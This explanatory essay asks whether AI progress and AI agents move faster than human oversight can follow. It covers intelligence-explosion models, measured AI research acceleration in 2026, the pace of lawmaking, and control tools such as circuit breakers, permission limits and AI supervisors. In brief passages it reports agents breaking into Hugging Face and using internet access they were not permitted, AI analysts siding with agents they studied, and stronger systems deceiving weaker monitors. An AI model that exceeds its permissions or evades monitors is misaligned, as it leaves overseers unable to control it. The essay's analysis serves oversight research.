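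Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a company can slow only itself, and that one pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. That may be true of a long pause. But in the pauses of 2026, leading companies could withstand a few weeks' delay and chose to accept it, so "forced" is too strong a word for their situation. It fits high-frequency trading better, where a firm that falls slightly behind may earn nothing from a race and has little choice but to speed up or leave.

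Most companies that use AI face less pressure to deploy systems they cannot supervise than the companies that build AI. An opinion column in NDTV Profit argues that a firm that refuses to automate may lose to one that does, but so far the advantage is hard to see in company accounts. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of all companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share of American firms of all sizes using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

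Large companies are adopting agents quickly, but most had not scaled them up by summer 2026. If dropping supervision brings a firm little extra profit, its payoff of 4 in the game falls closer to 3, and a smaller accident cost is enough to deter it from doing so. Companies may also be slow because they have to reorganise their work and data before agents are useful. This delay gives supervisors time to learn, but it would protect them less if the software became easier to install.

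Legal responsibility can restrain companies too, if the consequences are serious enough. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a fare and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars. A company that saves millions by automating customer service can easily pay such claims. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, lost far more. In October 2023, another driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because regulators said the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in 2024.

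The Cruise case was fairly simple because everyone knew which company's car was involved. Courts would find it harder to assign responsibility for damage caused by interactions between several companies' systems, as with the two bookshops. Each owner could show that its software had followed a reasonable rule, so neither might expect to pay enough in damages to make supervising the software worthwhile.

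## Could AI development itself move faster than human decisions?

Courts and regulators learn from cases, and the lessons are useful only if the next system resembles the last one. When a technology improves fast, its supervisors have little time to understand each generation before another replaces it. This problem is separate from how fast a system acts, which limits the time they have to correct a single episode. Knight Capital's router, for example, acted fast but was running an old program that nobody was improving.

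Suppose a regulator needs two years to study a type of system and write rules for it. The rules come one generation late if a new generation appears every two years, but eight generations late if one appears every three months. By then, the rules may forbid something the latest systems no longer do and fail to cover their new abilities.

### Good's explosion and Bostrom's ratio

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote his conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion", but they think "unquestionably" is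 too strong. The explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some step in the process cannot speed up.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats Good's claim as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much intelligence a system gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly describes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the optimisation power that people and machines apply to improving it, divided by its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve.

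Once the system does most of this work itself, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows by the same amount each year, so there is no explosion. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The ratio makes the disagreement clear but doesn't settle it, because neither quantity has an agreed unit.

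Bostrom also classified takeoffs as fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or longer). He thought a slow takeoff would leave time to build new institutions. A moderate one would allow some response, but little time for testing or for difficult agreements between countries. He thought people might notice nothing unusual during a fast one until it was over.

### How fast is a "slow" takeoff?

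In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could gain an overwhelming lead over the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might do so within weeks or even hours. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool whose tools were unusually good at making better tools. He doubted that it could outgrow the whole economy, because real companies get most of their improvements from other companies and cannot keep their own discoveries to themselves for long.

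Hanson also thought growth could become much faster. The world economy took roughly a thousand years to double in the age of farming and now takes a couple of decades. He thought another jump of similar size could cut the doubling time to weeks or months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project or the whole economy would grow that fast. Power would probably remain more widely spread if the whole economy did, as Hanson expected, but a parliament would struggle to keep up in either case.

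In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that could be checked against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, about six times the recent rate of roughly 3%, at which output takes more than 23 years to double. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would probably be moderate under Bostrom's classification. The economy could double during a government's four-year term and then double again in the following year.

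People who expect a slow takeoff may still expect an emergency. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano has long expected a relatively gradual takeoff but now thinks there is a real danger of people losing control of AI very soon, permanently and with disastrous results.

### A model of software that improves software

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating through better software alone. This matters because chip factories take years to build, so a takeoff that depended on new ones probably couldn't happen in months. They assume that AI systems already do all the research. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of the AI, or when an improvement in its abilities helps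 research as much as doubling the copies would.

Their key quantity, *r*, is the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. One more doubling of software therefore requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. But the AI workforce is also twice as productive as it was during the last doubling. The time each doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of

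2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

When *r* is 1, the two effects balance and software doubles at regular intervals. When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, so progress accelerates. When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle". The table uses their illustrative assumption that the first doubling takes a month (30 days).

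| *r* | Time for each doubling | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 296 days | 4.4 years |
| 1 | Same as the last | 150 days | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter than the last | 121 days | 188 days |
| 3 | 37% shorter than the last | 73 days | 80 days |

With *r* at 1.2, the doubling times never add up to more than 275 days, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely good in nine months. Physical limits would stop the improvement before then, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

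The difference between 0.7 and 1.2 matters much less at the beginning than later. Even the fizzle brings a 32-fold improvement within ten months. Eth and Davidson think this might be roughly comparable to the recent yearly progress of leading AI systems, including the gains from new hardware. But it would start from systems that could already replace AI researchers. A government unprepared at the start could therefore be in trouble with or without an explosion.

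If the first doubling took a year instead of a month, every period in the table would be about 12 times as long. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* builds on Eth and Davidson's work by modelling this initial speed-up in more detail, along with the distance to the limits of software.

### What is *r*, and does it need more chips?

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, measured effort by the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson report that Epoch's central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data needed in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles.

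Eth and Davidson then adjust for improvements that these figures leave out, such as new abilities, and arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, while the AI researchers in their scenario would not. They put the chance of a software explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%. The adjustments rest largely on judgement, and the final range includes both progress that clearly slows down and a rapid explosion. The historical data therefore make an explosion plausible but do not show that it is likely.

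The most important dispute is about computing power. Researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, compared with 10% for final training runs. A million new AI researchers sharing the same chips could spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software lets each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn about large models from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems doing research with plenty of time could find mistakes before running an experiment, and could work on methods that need little computing power.

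This reply depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If software became four times as efficient, a laboratory could run four times as many experiments of the old size. But if its best models also became four times larger, and tests had to grow in proportion to be informative, it could run no more experiments than before. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power in experiments.

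Training takes time too, often months for the largest models. Suppose the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before. All the runs together then take at most 20 months, however many there are. If each takes 75% as long, the limit is eight months. If runs kept getting shorter like this, training time would delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, though developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving the models.

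*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also stresses generation time, the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once. It argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time.

People can set a minimum time between model generations. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not let a newly trained frontier model work on future models for 14 days, except on safety. Dario Amodei wants the US Congress to require 60 to 90 days. With a 90-day wait, a developer could complete no more than four generations a year, even if training took no time. The wait would do less to slow improvements that don't need a new model, such as better tools for an existing one.

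### Why the critics expect no explosion

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, questioned the idea of intelligence behind Good's argument in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and surroundings. In his view, a brain cannot become much more capable just by redesigning itself, because most human ability comes from outside the brain, from language, tools, books and other people. He concluded that no individual could build a greater intelligence alone, and that an AI would be one more contributor to what civilisation builds collectively.

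MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes Chollet's claim that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". Chollet supported it with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. MIRI answers that the real world contains only a small and orderly part of all possible problems. The human brain works much better than other primates' brains across a very wide range of environments, including the Moon, which evolution never prepared it for.

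The reply works against the theorem but not against Chollet's point about civilisation. However, the facts relevant to that point have changed since 2017. AI models now learn from a large part of what civilisation has written, and companies run them in groups of thousands. These systems are more like an addition to the scientific workforce than like the isolated brain Chollet had in mind.

Chollet also observed that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this criticism in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that requires strong evidence, which its defenders have not provided. He adds that good ideas become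 harder to find, bottlenecks hold back the rest of a process, and physical limits eventually stop growth.

One of his examples is the computer chip. By 2014, keeping up the usual rate of improvement took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is just over four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same period. This gives an *r* of roughly 5, about the same as the figure Eth and Davidson cite for graphics chips. The example is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, as the critics say, but not that *r* is below 1. An explosion is still possible if ideas get harder to find slowly enough.

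Thorstad's other main argument is that large increases in computing produce much smaller gains in intelligence. Exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear improvement in chess ratings and weather forecasts. But the result depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither the rating nor the odds measures how much more a system could do in the world, which is what matters for control. Thorstad's point about the burden of proof is harder to answer, because estimates of *r* still vary widely.

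Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI methods may improve rapidly but deny that this would transform society quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption takes decades because people have to change their habits, organisations their procedures and lawmakers their rules. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and the way they worked. Adoption is slower still in areas where mistakes can kill, such as medicine and driving. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that high test scores translate into useful work.

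Their account fits what companies have reported so far, which is rapid adoption of agents with little effect on most profits. It fits AI laboratories less well, because a laboratory can use a new model for research on the day training ends, without waiting for customers or regulators. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, ran on a model OpenAI did not plan to release. Slow adoption keeps society from depending on AI too soon, but it does little to protect against a dangerous model inside the company that made it.

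### What the measurements of 2026 show

Recursive self-improvement has no single definition. Some people use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, and others only when AI does all the work. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers, the computing power used for training and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires

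*r* × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of AI capabilities to better algorithms) > 1.

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. In Eth and Davidson's scenario, where AI does all the research, the last two factors multiply to 1, so only *r* matters. While people still do much of the work, those two factors may be smaller. If *r* is 1.4 and the other two multiply to 0.5, the product is 0.7, and progress cannot sustain its own acceleration even though *r* is above 1.

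Cunningham and colleagues quantify the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They calculate that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research about 2.4 times as productive, but it would need to become four times as productive to meet the condition. They call this a rough calculation and say that the gain per point has been rising.

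An acceleration could also be narrow or temporary. AI might improve quickly at writing efficient code, where it can check the results, and slowly at work whose success is harder to judge. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better engineering can at most double its speed. Progress would then jump and stall until AI could help with whatever was holding it back. A narrow acceleration might do little for the economy but still weaken human control, since AI could also improve quickly at hacking, where a model can check for itself whether an attempt has worked.

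Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Both estimates date from September 2026, and the gap between them suggests that the public data can't settle much.

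Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons: OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the one before, and further progress would need exponentially more money and computing. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more, and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find.

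In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution. The share also doesn't measure speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

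The company separately watches for the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a value above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

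METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

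This finding weakens Naam's claim that there was no acceleration, but he could not have seen much of the evidence because several of the models behind it were unreleased. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump and an otherwise steady pace.

The result is also fragile. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for the tests than other companies' models.

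Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it could help others go faster. That is a fair reason, but McCandlish acknowledged that the company also has a commercial interest in secrecy.

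Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, much more than the twofold increase in pace. They may have overestimated the benefit, or other steps in the work may have limited the overall pace. By Amdahl's law, if half of the work becomes 12 times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes less than twice as fast.

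A single doubling in the pace of progress is not an explosion. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, ten years of earlier progress would take five years. If it kept doubling every year from there, the same progress would take just over two. METR's data cover only about a year of faster progress, which is too little to tell these cases apart. The company was also adding computing power during that time. McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

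On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not meet its threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

In a September paper, more than 20 other researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that according to some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. An extrapolation assumes the trend will continue, so it cannot show whether a bottleneck will interrupt that trend.

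### Which takeoffs would outrun a law?

The European Union's AI Act is a real decision cycle to compare with these forecasts. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, were to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. That puts 79 months between the proposal and the first of these duties.

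| Takeoff | Speed | Compared with 79 months |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's fast takeoff | Minutes to days | Over before lawmakers could meet |
| Software explosion (*r* = 1.2) | 1,024-fold in six months | Less than a tenth of the time |
| Software fizzle (*r* = 0.7) | 32-fold in ten months, 1,024-fold in 4.4 years | Too fast at first, then slower |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | World output doubles in four years, then in one | Output triples at the four-year pace and grows almost 100-fold at the one-year pace |
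| Bostrom's slow takeoff | Decades or longer | Time for several such laws |

Only the last of these would leave a legislature time to pass a law, see how it worked and correct it. If lawmakers began work on a law like the AI Act only at the start of a moderate takeoff of five or six years, the takeoff would end before the law's duties applied.

Governments can act faster than this. When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the original proposal was 19 months old and had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added some, which applied from August 2025, about 32 months after the release. Officials who already have legal powers can act sooner. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about a month. A response within four months could matter in a takeoff that lasted a year, but it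 would be too slow for one that lasted days.

A law can also fall behind AI development without an intelligence explosion. If the pace METR estimated at Anthropic stayed constant, then in the 79 months the AI Act took, the company's models would make as much progress as in about twelve and a half years at the earlier rate.

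## Can people keep control of processes faster than themselves?

Nuclear reactors show that people can control a process far too fast for them to follow. In a reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons, and one generation of neutrons can follow another in a fraction of a millisecond. No operator can respond to a single generation, yet operators have run power stations on this reaction since the 1950s.

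### How operators control a chain reaction

A reactor's power is steady when each generation of neutrons is as large as the one before. If each is 0.1% larger, the power grows at a rate that depends on the average time between generations. In a training handbook for the US Department of Energy, DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), an example reactor has a generation time of 0.00005 seconds for neutrons that atoms release as they split. Another 0.65% of the neutrons come from the decay of the fragments, an average of 12.5 seconds later. Averaged over both kinds, the generation time is

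0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.081 seconds.

Fewer than one neutron in 150 arrives late, but these few make the average about 1,600 times longer.

The growth time is the time the power takes to rise by a factor of about 2.7, and it equals the generation time divided by the excess. At an excess of 0.1%, the growth time is 81 seconds with delayed neutrons and 0.05 seconds without them. *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, lecture notes from Brigham Young University, uses a reactor with a slightly longer generation time. Its power would rise by 1.2% in a second with delayed neutrons and 117-fold without them.

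In the simple model of steering, no correction works if the response delay is longer than the growth time, which is 1.44 doubling times. An operator who takes 20 seconds to respond is well within that limit when the growth time is 81 seconds, but far too slow when it is a twentieth of a second.

Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it depends on them. Once the excess reaches 0.65%, the other neutrons can sustain the reaction on their own, and the reactor is "prompt critical". According to DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), its power could then rise by several thousand percent in less than a second, so operators never let the excess get near this threshold in normal operation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculates that at an excess of 1.2%, with no delayed neutrons, the power would in theory multiply by about 10^87 in a second, though a real reactor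 would destroy itself long before that.

Yet operators of one type of research reactor, the TRIGA, deliberately cross the threshold to produce short pulses. This is safe because the fuel, as it heats up, suppresses the reaction faster than any person or machine could insert a control rod. People can therefore control a fast process through its design and through limits set beforehand, with operators handling only the slow part.

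This works only if the design is right and people respect the limits. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators had disabled several safety systems, and a flaw in the control rods caused the emergency shutdown to briefly strengthen the reaction.

Slow steps can affect AI systems much as delayed neutrons affect a reactor. An agent that takes a second per step but waits an hour for a person's approval at one step in 150 averages 25 seconds a step. Laboratory experiments and long training runs slow AI down in the same way. This margin also disappears once the process can continue without the slow steps, for example if the agent finds a way to act without approval or the company stops requiring it.

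The margin is less dependable for AI than for reactors. Physicists have measured the share of delayed neutrons, and no competitor can reduce it to save money. Nobody has measured how much of an AI system's work must wait for something slow, and developers are trying to reduce that share. Unlike neutrons, AI agents can also look for ways around their restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did. People would have to build and maintain most of AI's safety margin themselves.

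### Circuit breakers and rate limits

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts or slows a process when a measured quantity crosses a limit fixed in advance. It can act at machine speed because people have already made the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that stock exchanges wrote their rules "when everyone was calm".

A five-second pause in trading helped end the Flash Crash, and American regulators then added several rules for pausing trading. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 regulators began to replace this rule with price bands, which for the largest companies are usually 5% either side of the share's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses.

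Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting trading across the whole market. The old rule required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, so it was not triggered on the day of the Flash Crash, when the index fell by just over 9%. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has stopped trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, and each time the market reopened without collapsing.

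A poorly chosen limit can also make things worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before the limit stopped them. The authorities then suspended the rule.

Sandberg explains that a good trigger measures a quantity that crosses the limit whenever a halt is necessary and only then. Otherwise, the rule causes false alarms or misses real dangers. A rule that measures prices and trading volume may miss a change in how shares move together, even if that change signals trouble throughout the market. Circuit breakers therefore stop only the events that somebody described beforehand, and can create a false sense of security about the rest.

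A limit also has to be connected to the process it is meant to stop. By 2012, American regulations required brokers to have automatic controls on the orders they sent to the market. Knight Capital lost its money anyway, because its risk monitor could not stop its router.

A company could limit how many files an agent deletes in an hour, how much it spends or how many outside computers it contacts. Halving the rate of harmful actions would halve the damage done in the time people take to respond. But a limit on each agent may not restrain a large group. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged only about 25 actions each, or one every two and a half hours, so a speed limit for individual agents would hardly have affected them. A rule that halted the tests as soon as any agent reached the internet would have worked much better, if the software could detect that access.

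### Making fast systems wait

A second way to deal with speed is to make it less useful. Budish and his colleagues proposed doing this in share trading by holding an auction every tenth of a second and matching all the orders in each auction at a single price. A trader who is a millisecond faster than a rival would benefit only if news arrived in the last millisecond before an auction, or about 1% of the time. Otherwise, both orders would arrive in time for the same auction, and the one with the better price would win.

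Evidence that this would help is indirect. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill found that races between fast traders accounted for about a fifth of the trading volume in large British shares, and estimated that eliminating them would cut the cost of trading by 17%. This shows that the races are expensive, but the study did not test the auctions.

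Batches a tenth of a second apart are enough to weaken a race between machines, but human supervisors would need hours or days between batches to have time to think. The two bookshops, for instance, could let their programs change prices only once a day.

Software companies often use a related method called staged release, in which an update goes to a few computers first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. After a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, CrowdStrike promised to use staged release for updates of that type. If the faulty update had gone to 1% of those computers first, it would have crashed about 85,000. Staged release works well for faults that appear quickly, but a fault that takes a month to appear will get through a one-day trial.

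Delaying changes gives people more time to review them but doesn't increase the number of reviewers. If 1,000 agents propose 6,000 changes an hour, a daily batch contains 144,000 changes. Supervisors might find it easier to judge the batch's combined effect than to judge each change separately, as an accountant checks a day's total before looking at individual payments. But they could miss a harmful change that had little influence on the combined effect.

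Waiting is also risky when an opponent does not wait. A hospital could hold back its own agents' changes until the evening, but criminals could attack in the meantime, so it would have to exempt the software that blocks intruders. Companies under commercial pressure would probably ask for exemptions too, and a rule with many exemptions would no longer slow the processes that most need slowing.

### Limiting what a system may do

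People can also let a system work at full speed while restricting the harm it can do. The company gives each agent access only to the tools and data its task requires, and a person must approve any irreversible action. For example, an agent can draft a thousand contracts overnight, but a person has to sign them.

Suppose one in a hundred of the 6,000 hourly changes is irreversible. If the 20 reviewers checked only those 60, they could spend 20 minutes on each instead of 12 seconds. People can correct the other 5,940 afterwards, so a delay in checking them matters much less.

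Limiting an AI agent's permissions also limits the damage its mistakes can do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and gave large discounts to staff who asked. A later version at The Wall Street Journal's offices gave away a games console, ordered live fish and lost more than $1,000. The agent's judgement was poor, but the losses were trivial because it controlled only a small shop.

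Permission limits are difficult to apply because many ordinary actions, such as sending an email or revealing a secret, can't be undone. An agent that needed no approval to send emails could send out private data, but if it needed approval for every email, its supervisors would soon be approving requests without reading them, as Anthropic's testers did. A person or program therefore has to decide which actions are dangerous, but a series of harmless-looking steps can have a result that nobody would have approved.

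The limits are also only as secure as the software that enforces them. OpenAI's agents had no permission to use the internet or to control the package store, but they did both.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that permissions can outlast their purpose. For example, an agent may keep carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs. They propose giving each agent a named owner, a written purpose, only the access that purpose needs and an expiry date. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents that nobody had approved, and only one in five had a procedure for retiring them. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough at best. An expiry date is still a good safeguard because it stops an agent that people have forgotten.

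Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties will not apply before December 2027.

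Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists most of what effective oversight requires, but sets no maximum response delay. A stop button could therefore comply and still be useless for a system that does its damage in seconds. Gaube and colleagues stress that people must be able to understand when intervention is necessary and have the power to make it work. A stop button gives them only the power to intervene.

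People also divide oversight into layers. One person may correct individual outputs in real time, while developers study weeks of results and retrain the system, and compliance officers enforce legal duties. People in the slower layers do not have to keep up with each action. Like a reactor's designers, they can change the system before the next fault. But they cannot undo harm that has already happened, so layered oversight works better for a system that makes many small mistakes than for one that might make a single disastrous mistake.

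Article 14 may not apply to many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, which depends mainly on what a company intends them for. An agent that answers emails and books travel could therefore fall outside Article 14 even if it had access to a company's bank account. The researchers also find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems built to work largely without people. Legislators could meet this objection by classifying agents by what they can do, such as moving money or deleting records, as well as by their intended use.

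### AI systems that supervise other AI systems

An AI supervisor can read everything another system writes, as fast as that system writes it, without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated check did far better than the human testers. This is the best reason to think that people could keep up with fast systems by using other fast systems.

The check blocked 89% of the commands, so about a ninth got through. By the rough formula for damage, a check this good would compensate for a ninefold increase in speed, which is close to the advantage agents had over office workers in 2025, but not for a hundredfold increase. Anthropic planted these commands itself. A system trying to deceive the check might choose commands that looked harmless, and the check could then block a much smaller share.

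A more capable system would also be better at getting past its supervisor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, treats supervision as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and gives both sides chess-style ratings. In one game, a debate, the stronger system tries to persuade a judge of a wrong answer. The paper estimates that oversight in this game would succeed 51.7% of the time if the stronger system were rated 400 points higher, and less often as the gap grew.

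In debates, a supervisor rated 400 points below the system it oversees fails almost half the time. A chess player who is 400 points behind can expect to win only about one game in eleven, so the truth appears to give the weaker debater an advantage. But a supervisor with that failure rate is too unreliable to trust with an irreversible decision. The result is less worrying for moderately smarter systems if developers can supervise each one with another that is nearly as capable.

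Nearly equal systems may instead make the same mistakes. Suppose two checks each miss 11% of dangerous commands. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 1.2%. If the second misses 60% of what the first misses, 6.6% will get through, and if they miss exactly the same commands, the second check adds nothing.

There is good evidence that AI systems share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Developers train their models on much of the same text and often by similar methods. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges tend to favour models similar to themselves.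 The AI analysts that took the side of the agents they were studying for METR may be an example of this favouritism.

A company could reduce this problem by choosing an AI supervisor from another developer, giving it different information, or using simple programs to check whatever they can. A program that checks a payment against a spending limit does not share a language model's blind spots. In Anthropic's second vending-machine trial, a second AI agent acted as chief executive. Results were much better in Anthropic's own offices, though the models and tools had also improved, and the same arrangement lost money at the newspaper. Apparently, both agents could miss tricks that a human shopkeeper would have noticed.

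People must also decide whether to trust an AI supervisor. They can test it on planted errors, as Anthropic did, without reading all the work it checks. But they can plant only errors they have thought of, so this test has much the same weakness as a circuit breaker.

### Slowing development

People need time to design and test these safeguards, and a new generation of AI may arrive before they have finished. Rosenbacke and colleagues count intervention as control only while it can still change the outcome. They suggest that developers publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it.

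If a developer builds a model every three months and a full check takes four, each model waits a month longer than the last for its check to begin. The twelfth would wait 11 months, by which time the developer would have built three more. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". They want each developer to announce in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next major step. They do not ask anyone to slow down, but such a rule would slow development if the checks took longer than expected.

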